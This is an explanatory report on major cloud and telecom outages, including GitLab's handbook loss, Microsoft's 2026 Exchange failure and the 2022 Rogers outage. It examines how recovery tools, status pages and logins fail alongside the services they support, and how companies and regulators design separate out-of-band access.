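On 12 June 2025, a faulty change made parts of Google Cloud crash repeatedly around the world. GitLab, which hosts source code, runs much of its service on Google's machines, and its *Incident Review* (2025) describes the outage from a customer's side.

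GitLab's paging worked, and at 18:06 UTC the on-call engineer received more than 17 pages within minutes. The team saw that the failing services all used Google's storage and concluded that Google was at fault. But they could not open a support case, because Google's customer console was down. GitLab's handbook, which contained the procedure for reaching Google urgently, was also down, apparently because GitLab published it through a service that needed Google's storage. The engineers struggled to remember the procedure and the number that identifies GitLab as a Google customer.

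At 18:32 one of them got through on a Slack channel the two companies shared. Google acknowledged the outage on its public status page at 18:49, an hour after it began. According to Google's incident report, the delay occurred because the outage had also taken down the systems that publish the status page.

GitLab's measurements had gaps too, because it kept them in Google's storage, but it still had Slack and an outside service for managing incidents, which were enough to assemble people and assign roles. The missing handbook probably added little to GitLab's downtime. The outage hit all three zones that GitLab used, so its engineers had nowhere to move the traffic and mostly had to wait for Google. Losing the handbook would have mattered far more if they had needed it to switch to another provider.

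### Why a false "all normal" is worse than no page

When a site fails, its engineers have to decide whether to look for the fault in their own systems or in a supplier's. If the supplier's status page wrongly shows green, they are more likely to search their own systems for a fault that is in the supplier's.

Suppose that an engineer initially puts the chance that her cloud provider is to blame at 30%. The provider's page is always green when the provider is healthy, and she believes that it promptly reports 95% of real faults. Seeing green, she should lower the chance to about 2%:

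(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 0.02.

But in the first hour of a very large outage, the page may be down along with everything else. If it promptly reports only 20% of such faults, green lowers the chance only to about 26%:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26.

She has almost ruled out the provider, though there is still a 25% chance that it is at fault. A blank status page would have left her estimate at 30% and might have made her suspicious.

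The engineer might then make things worse by undoing her company's latest release, which was fine, or by shutting down working machines to replace them. During the S3 outage, AWS could not launch new virtual machines normally, so trying to replace machines might have left her with fewer than she started with.

GitLab's engineers avoided this by asking what the failing services had in common. Engineers can also check Downdetector, a site that counts users' complaints, but it ran slowly during the S3 outage, according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. Users also blame the wrong company. During Microsoft's outage in November 2026, complaints about Outlook peaked at about 130,000, but Downdetector also recorded about 1,000 each for AWS and Gmail (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Works To Address Massive Outage Across Copilot, Teams*). Some of the AWS and Gmail complaints were probably about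 Microsoft.

### Cloudflare's separate page fails anyway

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. It already hosted its status page entirely outside its own network, as critics of AWS and Google recommended, when a fault in its bot-detection system stopped much of that traffic on 18 November 2025. The status page went down at about the same time.

According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, this was a coincidence. But the engineers could not know that at the time, and some suspected an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page. A coincidence that looks deliberate can mislead a provider's own engineers, much as a status page that wrongly shows green misleads its customers.

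Customers also had trouble logging in to the dashboard where they control their Cloudflare settings. Unlike the status page, the dashboard depended on Cloudflare's network. Its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test of whether a visitor is human, which had failed. People who were already logged in kept their access, but most others could not get in, including customers who might have wanted to send their traffic around Cloudflare until the fault was fixed.

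### Eleven thousand messages at Microsoft

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for almost 24 hours because of a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that handle its connections. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect appeared when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams, the chat and meetings product, had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. When servers stopped responding, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too.

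Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), a summary of the preliminary report, says that more than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. Waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as engineers restarted it. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help, because the faulty change dated from July. Engineers began installing a fix at 11:20 PM Pacific time, more than 13 hours after Microsoft first said publicly that it was investigating the email problem.

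Coordination was difficult too. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) cites a memo by Amanda Silver, a vice-president responsible for the group that runs these services. The responders exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, in what Silver called a "fog of war". They struggled to keep track of one another's theories and decisions because diagnostic data was scattered across separate internal tracking systems.

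If they sent all those messages within 24 hours, a new one arrived about every eight seconds. An engineer who spent five seconds on each would have needed 15 hours to read them all. Everyone read some chats and missed others, so one group could easily keep pursuing a theory that another had already ruled out.

The outage disrupted Teams, among other products, but Microsoft's engineers appear to have kept their own chat. Office Watch says that Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people, and the responders sent thousands of messages. Silver, in the memo as Reuters reports it, blames the scattered data and does not mention faults in Teams. Millward describes a fault in Teams in North America earlier that morning, but Microsoft said it had fully restored service 45 minutes before its first notice about Exchange. Some responders may have had trouble with Teams during the day, but nobody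 has reported that it delayed the repair.

*Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) quotes George Gerchow, the chief security officer of Bedrock Data, who saw the messages as evidence of a problem with people and process. When responders can't all see the same picture, he said, "a bug that should take hours turns into a full day down". This is plausible, but Gerchow was judging from press reports of the memos. The swamped servers and unusable undo tools would have caused a long outage even with perfect coordination, and Microsoft has not published an estimate of how much time the confusion added.

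Microsoft has since declared a "Code Red", making this work the team's highest priority, and set a one-hour target for resolving future worldwide incidents. Its plans include shedding load, keeping regions' traffic apart and using AI agents to help with diagnosis. Office Watch's *Microsoft Code Red* (2026) pointed out on 2 December that nothing had changed yet for customers and advised them to keep a backup plan.

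Customers had some trouble finding out what was going on. Microsoft's status page was temporarily down when Millward's publication, CRN, checked it that morning, but the company posted updates on X. The page might have shared a component with the failing services, or too many people might have opened it at once. The Stack reported that in an earlier Teams outage, Microsoft first directed users to its admin centre for details and later admitted that the admin centre was also affected. TechRepublic's *Microsoft's 8-Hour Outage Leaves Thousands Without Email* reports that the admin centre went down again in January 2026.

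### The chlorine alarm

*Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that the outage also blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, and that 15 guests were then injured.

If that is right, the hotel was using an office service as part of a safety system. This is an easy mistake to make, because a phone message reaches the right person faster than a light on a control panel, and it works nearly every day. But a missing warning looks the same as a normal reading, so the staff had no reason to check unless they knew that the alerts travelled through Microsoft and that Microsoft was down. A siren in the building would not have needed the internet. Regular test messages would also help, provided that somebody is responsible for acting when one fails to arrive.

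### Copies, second providers and telephones

GitLab concluded that it should keep urgent procedures and contact details offline or in several places. An offline copy is easy to make and would have given its engineers the customer number they could not remember. But copies go out of date. Suppose a runbook contains 20 details, such as server names, commands and phone numbers, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any month. The chance that all 20 are still correct is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, after three months and below 1% after a year.

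A wrong command in a runbook could do damage, though not every wrong detail ruins a repair. A company can keep copies current by having its laptops download the runbooks every night, but the copies only help if people can unlock the laptops without the company's login service. Paper suits the few facts that rarely change, such as account numbers and suppliers' emergency phone numbers.

Even a frequently updated copy of status notices can become outdated when its source fails. The University of Pennsylvania's *Microsoft's Incident Report for PennO365* (2026) republishes Microsoft's notices from the university's admin console every 15 minutes, so staff can read them without access to the console. When the console is down, the page can only show the last notices it received, which may well describe a time with fewer problems. Clearly displaying the time of the last update would at least warn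 readers that the notices might be old.

Renting the tools from a second provider protects against faults in a company's own systems. Corey Kirkendoll, who runs a firm in Texas that sells Microsoft services, told Millward that a backup email service from another supplier, OpenText, had helped during the November outage. But two suppliers may rent from the same cloud. In 2017, Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' list of companies affected by the S3 outage included these:

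| Company | What customers use it for |
|---|---|
| PagerDuty | Paging on-call engineers |
| Slack and HipChat | Chat |
| StatusPage | Hosting status pages |
| Twilio | Sending texts and making calls automatically |
| New Relic | Monitoring |

A company could have rented each tool from a different supplier and still had trouble with all of them that morning, so counting suppliers is a poor measure of independence. The list does not show how badly each supplier was affected, and some may have lost only minor features. A customer has to ask where each supplier's service runs, and ask again from time to time, because suppliers move their systems. The login matters as much as the location. A backup chat service is no use if people can sign in only through the company's main login service and that service is down. Facebook's staff had this problem with Google Docs and Zoom.

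Backup tools also need regular use. In 2020, AWS staff were slow to post updates with their backup tool because they rarely used it. A team could run one small incident a month entirely on its backup chat and status page, which would also reveal expired passwords and people missing from the chat. Those incidents would go a little less smoothly.

An old remedy is a phone tree, in which each person calls a few others. If everyone calls three people, word from one caller reaches 120 others in four rounds, which takes about 24 minutes at two minutes a call. But if one of the first three people is asleep, 40 people hear nothing unless somebody has named a deputy. Phone numbers also go out of date, so the list needs testing.

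Office phones may fail too, because many offices make calls through the same software they use for chat. An October 2026 notice on the University of Pennsylvania's page concerned emergency calls made through Teams. Personal mobile numbers are safer. During the Microsoft outage, Kirkendoll's firm called and texted its customers, almost all of whom had problems.

It is hard to compare graphs or dictate a command over the telephone, and a call leaves no record. The telephone works better for one short message, such as a conference call number and the name of the person in charge.

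## How much longer do such outages last, and what ends them?

Losing the recovery path made some outages several times longer, and may have lengthened others by only a few per cent. Nobody has measured the added time directly, and companies seldom say how long their engineers waited for a missing tool. One of the most detailed outside accounts is of an outage at Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company.

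### Fourteen hours to find a deleted filter

On 8 July 2022, Rogers's whole network failed and more than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to a filter that staff deleted from some routers at 4:43 AM Eastern time. Without the filter, those routers flooded the core of the network with routing information. The core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept, crashed within 15 minutes.

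Rogers had a management network for reaching its equipment, but it ran through the core that had failed. The operations centre had no backup link from another provider. Staff relied on Rogers's own phone and internet service to communicate, so the company had to send SIM cards from rival operators to its sites. Engineers travelled to the routers to work on them. They misdiagnosed the fault because they could not read the error logs at first and the company had made several other changes that night. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Some customers had service again less than two hours later, and the outage ended after about 26 hours.

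Xona Partners conclude that the lack of remote access and backup links prolonged the outage, but they do not estimate by how much. Even with working access, the engineers would have had to decide which of the night's changes to undo. That would probably have taken much less than 14 hours, because the routers crashed so soon after the faulty change.

### Eleven outages compared

Each clock below starts with the fault or the first sign of trouble. "Not stated" means that the published account gives no separate time.

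| Outage | Cause found | Tools regained | Full service | Means that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | Not stated | 2 h (status page only) | 4 h 17 min | A full restart; Twitter for updates |
| Google, 2019 | 1 h 16 min | Not stated | 4 h 25 min | Secure sites; cutting low-priority traffic |
| AWS Kinesis, 2020 | 4 h 24 min | Not stated | 17 h 8 min | Logs; a staged restart; a backup tool for status updates |
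| Facebook, 2021 | Not stated | About 5 h 20 min (routes return) | About 7 h | Physical access; practice in restarting |
| Roblox, 2021 | About 50 h | Not stated | 73 h | Diagnostic tools run directly on servers |
| AWS, December 2021 | Not stated | Not stated | 6 h 52 min (network only) | Logs; moving and cutting traffic |
| Atlassian, 2022 | 1 h 15 min | 9 days (faster restore method) | Up to 14 days | Backups |
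| Rogers, 2022 | About 14 h | 19 h (staff remote access) | About 26 h | Site visits; rivals' SIM cards |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | At once, 3 min after the first alert | At most 1 h 20 min (first cluster back) | 4 h 22 min | Cutting load; adding capacity |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 min | 1 h 27 min | 14 h 32 min | Manual repair; limiting work; restarts |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Just under 24 h for some | Restarts; a newly written fix |

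The table omits CrowdStrike's faulty update because customers recovered at different speeds. Facebook gives no clock times, so its row uses the times that outside observers such as Martinho and Strickx recorded. Among the companies' own reports, only AWS's account of its October 2025 outage includes the time when engineers got repair tools back.

It is also hard to say exactly when an outage ended. Google Cloud gives three end times on one page: 15:40, 16:00 and 16:10. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT had substantially recovered after two and a half hours, but the last of OpenAI's services took nearly two hours more. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, puts Microsoft's downtime at just under a day for some customers. Yet Millward reported that, more than 30 hours after Microsoft began investigating, it still had not declared the outage over, because it was watching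 a backlog of email.

An outage can last a long time even when engineers keep their tools. During the Kinesis failure in 2020, they could reach the servers throughout, as far as AWS's account shows, yet Kinesis took 17 hours to recover. By 7:51 AM they had narrowed the cause to a couple of candidates. Every likely fix required restarting all the front-end servers, and choosing the wrong one would have meant restarting them twice. They spent almost two more hours confirming the cause and found that it was not the leading candidate, a shortage of memory. The restart took most of the remaining time.

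### How much of the delay came from missing tools?

The clearest estimate comes from OpenAI's outage in December 2024, because the engineers knew the cause at the start and normally had tools to undo a bad release. Installing the faulty program had taken 29 minutes. If removing it had taken about as long, and the clusters had then needed half an hour to settle, the outage would have lasted about an hour instead of more than four. OpenAI reports that recovery began as soon as engineers regained access to some of the control planes. An hour may be too optimistic, since some clusters struggled even after that.

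If Facebook's engineers could have reversed the command remotely within half an hour, the outage would have lasted a little over two hours instead of seven, assuming the careful restart still took an hour and three quarters. Atlassian's problem was a missing tool, and if its faster restore method had been ready on the first day, recovery might have taken about five days instead of 14.

In the October 2025 AWS outage, by contrast, engineers waited at most 37 minutes for their tools after finding the cause, about 4% of the 14 and a half hours. But repairing DynamoDB half an hour earlier would have left EC2 with fewer expired leases to renew. That might have saved a few minutes, or it might have prevented the collapse and with it most of the outage. AWS does not say how many leases EC2 could have renewed at once.

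These estimates suggest that losing or lacking a tool can make an outage roughly three or four times as long when the engineers already know what to do. When they don't, the effect of the missing tool is much harder to separate from the difficulty of diagnosis, as the Rogers and Roblox outages show.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers use a simple common-cause model to describe failures in which one cause disables both a system and its backup. Here the service is the system, and the tools used to repair it are the backup. The beta factor, β, is the share of the system's failures that also disable the backup. If the system fails λ times a year, βλ of those failures disable both and (1 − β)λ leave the backup working.

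Suppose a service has ten outages a year, and its repair tools are down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons. The tools will already be down when an outage starts 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 times a year, or about once a century, which a manager could reasonably ignore. But if 5% of the outages disable the tools, the engineers lose them 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times a year, or once every two years.

Now suppose that an ordinary outage lasts half an hour and one with the tools lost lasts six hours. Ignoring the once-a-century coincidence, the yearly downtime is:

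- ordinary outages: 9.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 hours
- outages with the tools lost: 0.5 × 6 = 3 hours

The 5% of outages that disable the tools therefore cause 3 ÷ 7.75, or about 39%, of the downtime. They would cause about 11% if β were 1%, and 57% if it were 10%.

In the model, losing the tools adds five and a half hours to an outage. Making the tools ten times as reliable, so that they are down only 0.01% of the time, would save about three minutes a year, because it would prevent only the cases where they happen to fail during an unrelated outage. Halving β would save far more, about 83 minutes a year. Excellent uptime for a company's monitoring or login service is therefore weak evidence that the service will be available during an outage.

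Measuring β is difficult for a single company. If β is 5%, a service with ten outages a year has a 36% chance of going two years without losing its tools, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The company would need about 60 outages without such a loss before it could be fairly confident that β was below 5%. That would take six years, and the engineers would probably have replaced much of the system by then.

The model also treats the tools as either working or lost, although Google's engineers in 2019 had tools that worked some of the time. In the model, the missing tools account for the whole difference between half an hour and six hours. But a fault big enough to disable the tools may also do more damage, so the outage might have lasted two or three hours even with working tools.

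### What studies of many outages found

Larger samples would help to estimate β, but researchers have mostly counted other things. For *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi and colleagues used news articles and public post-mortems to study 597 outages that occurred at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They coded each outage by duration, root cause, impact and fix, though the sources gave no root cause for more than half of the outages. They concluded that services with plenty of spare equipment still failed because such equipment helps only if every step of recovery works, from detecting the failure to switching over to a working backup.

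*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh et al., 2022) has better data on fewer services. It used Microsoft's internal post-mortems of 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, and classified what caused each fault and what delayed its detection and repair. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers mitigated about 80% of all the incidents without correcting code or configuration, for instance by going back to an earlier release or moving traffic elsewhere. Such measures are normally quick, but this means that most repairs rely on deployment and traffic tools that a large outage can disable.

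Some incidents at Teams lasted longer because monitoring had gaps. A company would fix such gaps by adding measurements, rather than by moving monitoring to separate machines, which addresses the loss of monitoring that normally works. Neither study gives the share of outages in which the fault also disabled the repair tools.

Newer work comes closer to answering the question but does not settle it. The AID study's small count came from one company, and Huang and colleagues counted self-sustaining overloads whether or not engineers had lost their tools. Li and colleagues chose cases in which recovery had failed, so their sample cannot show how often it fails. The 5% in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and the true figure could easily be several times smaller or larger.

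### Why the published cases can mislead

Companies choose which outages to write about. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, such as when a large share of requests to a control plane fail. Its list has 18 summaries since April 2011, slightly more than one a year. A ten-minute outage that disabled the engineers' dashboards would not appear there.

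This selection distorts the evidence in two ways. Suppose a company has 100 outages in which the tools work. Ninety last 20 minutes and ten last five hours. It has ten more in which the tools fail. Five of these last one hour and five last six hours. The company publishes reports only on outages longer than four hours.

In this example, the published reports make the loss of tools look much more common and much less harmful than it is. The tools failed in 9% of all outages, but in a third of the 15 that were published. Across all outages, the average length was three and a half hours when the tools failed and 48 minutes when they didn't. Among the published outages, the averages were six hours and five hours.

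Companies also write most of these accounts themselves, knowing that customers, investors and perhaps lawyers will read them. The accounts vary greatly in detail. APNIC Labs called Facebook's first statement "a state-of-the-art example of a vacuous statement", and even the much better post-mortem published the next day left important gaps. Companies have some good reasons to withhold details, since a precise description of their emergency access could help an attacker.

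An outside investigator can ask harder questions, but the public may not see the answers. In the published version of the Rogers review, 14 of the 27 timeline entries are completely blacked out, including every entry between 11:19 AM and 8:32 PM, when engineers found the cause. The review also relies mainly on what Rogers told the investigators.

Even a complete account could not show how long an outage would have lasted with working tools. Comparing similar faults comes closest. When Meta's faulty scheduler release stopped its own data store in 2025, engineers had a separate way to deliver a fix and contained the problem within minutes. But that fault had reached only one data centre, which by itself would have made it easier to handle than the 2021 outage. Published accounts are also biased towards companies that survived, because a company that permanently lost its data or access to its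 systems might go out of business without publishing a post-mortem.

### What ended them

Engineers ended the outages at Facebook and Rogers by going to equipment that they could not reach remotely. Thousands of CrowdStrike's customers also repaired many of the machines that its update had crashed by working on them in person. Rogers almost had no way to organise its engineers' visits, because its own network had failed and it had only a limited number of SIM cards from other operators.

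OpenAI and AWS regained control by reducing load, and OpenAI also added capacity. AWS reduced load in December 2021 and again in October 2025, when it limited work in several systems. One was Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, where AWS held back background jobs so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first. Rogers and Facebook needed similar measures once their equipment was working. Rogers limited how quickly phones could reconnect, because a flood of registrations might have brought the network down again.

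Atlassian could restore its customers' sites because its backups had survived the deletion. It had plenty of time to use them, since it kept backups for 30 days and the first customer complained after eight minutes. Google was worse off in 2019 because it had to rebuild lost configuration data, although much less was at stake.

Several outages ended because people knew enough to improvise. After replacing hardware didn't help, Roblox's engineers traced the slowdown to one feature of Consul. The Kinesis team knew that restarting its servers too quickly would overload them, and changed where the servers fetched their starting data so that they could start faster. Microsoft's engineers had to install a new fix, and Amazon's had to restart S3 at a size nobody had tried.

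Of the engineers who ended these outages, OpenAI's probably came closest to having no way into their systems, since their access depended entirely on improvised workarounds. AWS's engineers were nearly as short of knowledge in October 2025. They had no recovery procedure and spent almost two hours on other measures before they began the restarts that let EC2 recover.

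## How can engineers keep a separate way in?

Engineers need a second route to their equipment and a second way to prove who they are, in case the usual ones fail. Setting up the route mostly takes money and care. A backup login is harder to provide safely, because anything that helps an engineer get past a broken login service may also help an intruder.

### A cable into the router

Engineers usually manage a network over the network itself. Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, calls this in-band management in its *Network and service resilience guidance for communication providers*, first published in 2024. In-band management is cheap, but one wrong command can cut off both the customers and the engineer who sent it, leaving her no remote way to undo it. Ofcom warns that sending people to many scattered sites could take days.

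Out-of-band access often starts at the console port, a socket on the router that accepts typed commands over a direct cable. It normally works even when the router's network settings are wrong or missing. A console server is a small computer cabled to the console ports of nearby equipment, with its own outside connection through a cellular modem, a satellite dish or another carrier's line. An engineer at home connects to the server by its numerical address, so she does not need the company's DNS. She can then pick a router and type commands as if she were standing beside it. A remotely controlled power switch lets her restart a frozen router.

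Consoles are slow. Many run at 9,600 bits a second, or about 960 characters a second. At that speed, a retyped ten-line filter takes about a second to send, but a full configuration of 500,000 characters takes almost nine minutes to load on each router. Large companies therefore often also build a separate management network, with its own routers and links, which can carry software and monitoring data.

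### Rogers, 8 July 2022

The sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade crashed Rogers's core routers and the management network that depended on them. According to Xona Partners, Rogers first rated the upgrade high-risk, but its scoring algorithm rated the sixth phase low-risk because earlier phases had gone well. With that rating, the phase didn't need laboratory tests or higher approvals. The earlier successes were poor evidence about the risk of this phase, because it changed how the routers shared routes.

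Rogers' core equipment began failing within two minutes of the change at 4:43 AM. The incident manager started a conference call at 5:30. At 6:00 the chief technology officer told his counterparts at Bell and TELUS, two rival carriers, about the outage and warned them of possible cyberattacks. Staff reached the operations centre at 6:50. Rogers classed the outage as level 3 of three, which calls for a fully staffed emergency centre, but the outage had cut off most of the people Rogers needed to summon. Rogers took nearly five hours to send out the rival carriers' SIM cards.

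Outside organisations also waited to hear from Rogers. At 8:39 Rogers notified the companies that route 911 emergency calls, and it later explained that its operations centre had had no connection until then. The company that distributes Canada's public emergency alerts learned of the outage from the news and its own staff's disrupted service, and had to contact Rogers itself.

Lack of access was only one reason the diagnosis took 14 hours. The technicians suspected two of the night's changes. They concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, rather than the distribution routers, which were flooding them. The manufacturers' experts were not actively involved early on. With working consoles, the engineers could probably have read the error logs within the first hour or two and seen that the core routers had run out of memory, but they would still have had to work out where the flood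 was coming from.

Many Rogers customers could not reach 911 even though rival networks were working. Rogers's radio masts were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another carrier for emergency calls, although some newer phones did switch. Any backup that activates only when the main system appears completely down can fail in this way.

Rogers has since built a management network with its own core. At some sites it also installed out-of-band links from other carriers, which connect to the console equipment. Everyone on its incident and crisis teams now has a SIM card from another operator. Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory and suggested adding satellite links for the most important sites. A letter to the company, CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), records that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the measures. (The CRTC is Canada's telecoms regulator.)

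Rogers also decided to spend $261 million on separate cores for its mobile and fixed networks. A fault in one core should then leave staff with either their phones or their home internet, unless someone makes the same bad change to both at once.

### Six places where the routes can meet

A second route can fail along with the main one if they share even one layer. For each layer, the table gives one way to separate the routes and one way that separation can be lost without anyone noticing.

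| Layer | Separate arrangement | How it becomes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A battery for the console server and modem | Both plug into the routers' supply |
| Cable route | A second cable through another wall | The two cables meet in one duct down the street |
| Carrier | A line or SIM card from a rival | The rival rents part of the company's own network |
| Name look-up | Numerical addresses on laptops and paper | The remote-access program looks up a name before it connects |
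| Login | An account stored on the equipment | The console server checks passwords with the central login service |
| Building entry | Metal keys | The keys are in a cabinet that opens with a badge |

An emergency line can depend on the same mains power as the site it serves, even at equipment some distance away. UK core sites should withstand five days without mains electricity, and about four hours of backup is good practice for powered street cabinets, according to *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026), a summary by the trade body Comms Council UK. An emergency line that passes through such a cabinet could therefore fail on the first day of a five-day power cut that the core site is built to survive. Four hours of backup would cover about 93% of the power cuts that UK customers experience, according to figures that Ofcom cites.

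The measures that the CRTC (2025) listed for public comment include an industry committee's advice to run cables through separate ducts and separate building entrances. The committee warned that physically separate fibres do not guarantee service on their own. It also advised carriers to plan for staff being unable to get into a building, which matters if their last resort is to send somebody there.

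The Rogers outage also hit other telecoms companies that used Rogers's mobile network to run their own, and internet providers that mainly used its fixed lines. A business that had bought a backup line from one of those providers might have lost it along with its main Rogers line. Anyone buying a backup line therefore has to ask whose cables and core network the line uses.

Ofcom expects carriers to keep the DNS that serves customers separate from the DNS their own equipment uses, so that a failure in one does not bring down the other. This is worth doing, but the equipment still depends on a working DNS server. Engineers can avoid that dependence by keeping a printed list of addresses, although somebody has to keep it current.

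### Why the login is so often the hidden link

Nobody seems to have counted which layer is shared most often, but it is probably login, because companies share it on purpose. With one central login service, a company can remove a departing employee's access everywhere at once, require the same strong checks for every tool, and keep one record of who did what. Each tool that joins makes the company a little more secure, but it will also stop working if the login service does.

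The service also depends on many other systems. It may need DNS, a database, an accurate clock and a way to deliver a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. At a phone company, that text may travel over the network that has just failed. The CRTC's list recommends out-of-band access to core equipment and strong multi-factor login for the same equipment. Both are sensible, but the list does not explain how the second factor should work when the network is down.

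An engineer who proves her identity may still be unable to act, because another system often decides what she is allowed to do. At Meta, new permission checks of this kind made emergency tools depend on the company's web front end. People who are already logged in sometimes keep their access for a while, as some did at Facebook in 2021 and some of Cloudflare's customers did in 2025. Security teams have good reason to make sessions expire quickly, but this shortens the time that access lasts during an outage.

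The usual protection is a local account whose login details are stored on the router. Companies commonly set routers to try the central login service first and to accept the local account only if the service does not respond. This works when the service is unreachable, but it can fail when a faulty service still responds and rejects every login, because the router treats the rejection as valid. AWS's support centre turned customers away for much the same reason in October 2025. An engineer on the console should therefore be able to use the local account however the central service responds.

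### Behind the glass

The local account's password has to be kept somewhere engineers can reach during an outage but nobody uses on an ordinary day. The oldest method is a sealed, numbered envelope in a safe. Whoever opens it signs a paper log, and the company changes the password afterwards. A hardware key, a small device that proves its holder's identity by signing a message, is harder to copy than a password. It works in an outage only if the router can check the signature using data it already stores, without contacting a central service.

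Many companies also require two people, so that one dishonest or deceived employee cannot act alone. Suppose that two named managers each hold half of a password, and that each has a 70% chance of being reachable within an hour. Both are reachable only 49% of the time. If any two of five people can open the safe, the chance rises to about 97%:

1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.97.

An intruder still has to deceive two people, but can now choose among ten pairs. The calculation also assumes that when some of the five can't be reached, the reasons are unrelated. If they all use the same phone company and it fails, the chance of reaching two of them could be close to zero.

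A technique called secret sharing can divide a password in the same way. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of the five people holds one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but a single point fits every possible secret equally well. Combining the points requires a working computer with the right program, so an envelope in a safe with two locks may be better for a small company.

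Any use of these credentials should set off an alarm, since legitimate use is so rare. The equipment needs to keep its own record of what the engineer typed and send a copy elsewhere when the network returns, because the central logging system may be down. Microsoft has long advised companies that use its cloud login service to keep at least two emergency accounts, alert staff to every sign-in with them, and test them at least every 90 days. These accounts help when a company's own login rules or phones lock everyone out, but not when Microsoft's login service is down. After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised emergency access to its clusters for a different reason, to give engineers a way past controls that were too overloaded to respond.

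### An entrance for attackers too

Security engineers have good reasons to dislike emergency entrances. They skip normal checks by design, and a console often gives complete control of a router. The modem may be reachable by strangers, and its software may go years without an update because nobody thinks about it. An attacker can also use an outage to pose as a locked-out engineer who needs access urgently because millions of people are waiting. The company may not know whether the outage is an accident or an attack. Rogers was warning its rivals about cyberattacks more than an hour after its own change had caused the outage. A company that suspects an attack might reasonably hesitate to open its emergency entrances.

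Reliability engineers reply that lockouts cause serious disruption. Ofcom measures disruption in user-hours, the number of customers affected multiplied by the time they lose, and treats 80,000 user-hours on a fixed network as significant. The Rogers outage cut off 12 million customers, so it added that many user-hours every 24 seconds. These engineers can also point out that a separate management network improves security. Ofcom and Xona Partners both list among its benefits that it keeps customers, and anyone who breaks into the main network, away from the controls. After an attack, defenders also need a route that the attacker does not already control.

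The two sides should therefore be able to agree on the separate network, so the main dispute is over the separate login. A rough calculation shows why it is hard to settle. Suppose a large company suffers a lockout once in ten years, and an emergency login would shorten it by four hours at $12 million an hour. That makes the login worth $4.8 million a year. If a serious break-in would cost $500 million, the login loses its benefit once it raises the yearly chance of a break-in by about one percentage point. Nobody can measure a risk that small for a single company, so both sides can support their positions with plausible numbers.

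Some designs keep most of the benefit of emergency access while limiting the security risk. Engineers can restrict the emergency account to the console, so that a stolen password is useless to someone who can reach only the main network. They can also let one person read logs and settings but require a second person for any change. The modem can refuse incoming connections and call out to a fixed address when the main network fails, but it then has to detect partial failures, which many phones failed to do in the Rogers outage.

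Automatic rollback can restore a router without a separate way in. An engineer sends a change with a timer, say ten minutes. If she does not confirm the change in that time, perhaps because it has cut her off, the router returns to its previous settings. Rogers had not set this up on its core or distribution routers. Xona Partners thought it unclear whether rollback would have helped with the distribution routers. An engineer who confirmed the change within the first minute, before anything had visibly failed, would have cancelled the rollback.

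Emergency equipment also breaks without anyone noticing. Suppose a console link fails about once every two years, because a SIM card expires, a password changes or somebody pulls out a cable. If the company tests the link once a year and repairs any fault immediately, the link will be broken about 21% of the time. With monthly tests, it will be broken about 2% of the time. The tests also benefit security, because engineers can use them to update the software and check that the alarm goes off. Rogers held emergency drills before 2022, but they didn't reveal that staff lacked backup phones and the operations centre lacked a backup link. In a tabletop drill, someone can say they would call the routing team without anyone noticing that the call would fail.

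### What the rules require

Most telecoms rules on separate access are still fairly soft. Ofcom expects UK carriers to "consider whether it is appropriate" to build an out-of-band network. Those that manage their equipment in-band should at least keep management traffic in separate sub-networks and protect it from customers' traffic. The guidance carries some weight because, as Comms Council UK notes, Ofcom will use it as a starting point for enforcement after an outage. Ofcom revised the guidance in June 2026. In ISPreview's comparison of the old and new versions, *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026), the change that stood out concerned backup power at mobile masts.

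The EU's rules for banks are firmer. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires a firm that restores backup data on its own systems to use systems physically and logically separate from the one the data came from. Detailed rules under the Act also require a separate, dedicated network for administering computer systems. This requirement is among the rules on network security, so a rule made for security also provides something the reliability engineers wanted. A separate network does not by itself ensure that administrators can log in when the bank's main login service is down.

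Canada may go further than the UK. Carriers there already have to notify the authorities of major outages within set times and file full reports afterwards. In September 2025 the CRTC asked which recommended resilience measures should become mandatory. These measures include a separate management network and backup links from other carriers for operations centres. In a May 2026 letter (Omar, 2026, *Telecom*), CRTC staff asked more detailed questions, such as whether carriers planned to use satellites for out-of-band management and whether they should have to hold incident exercises.

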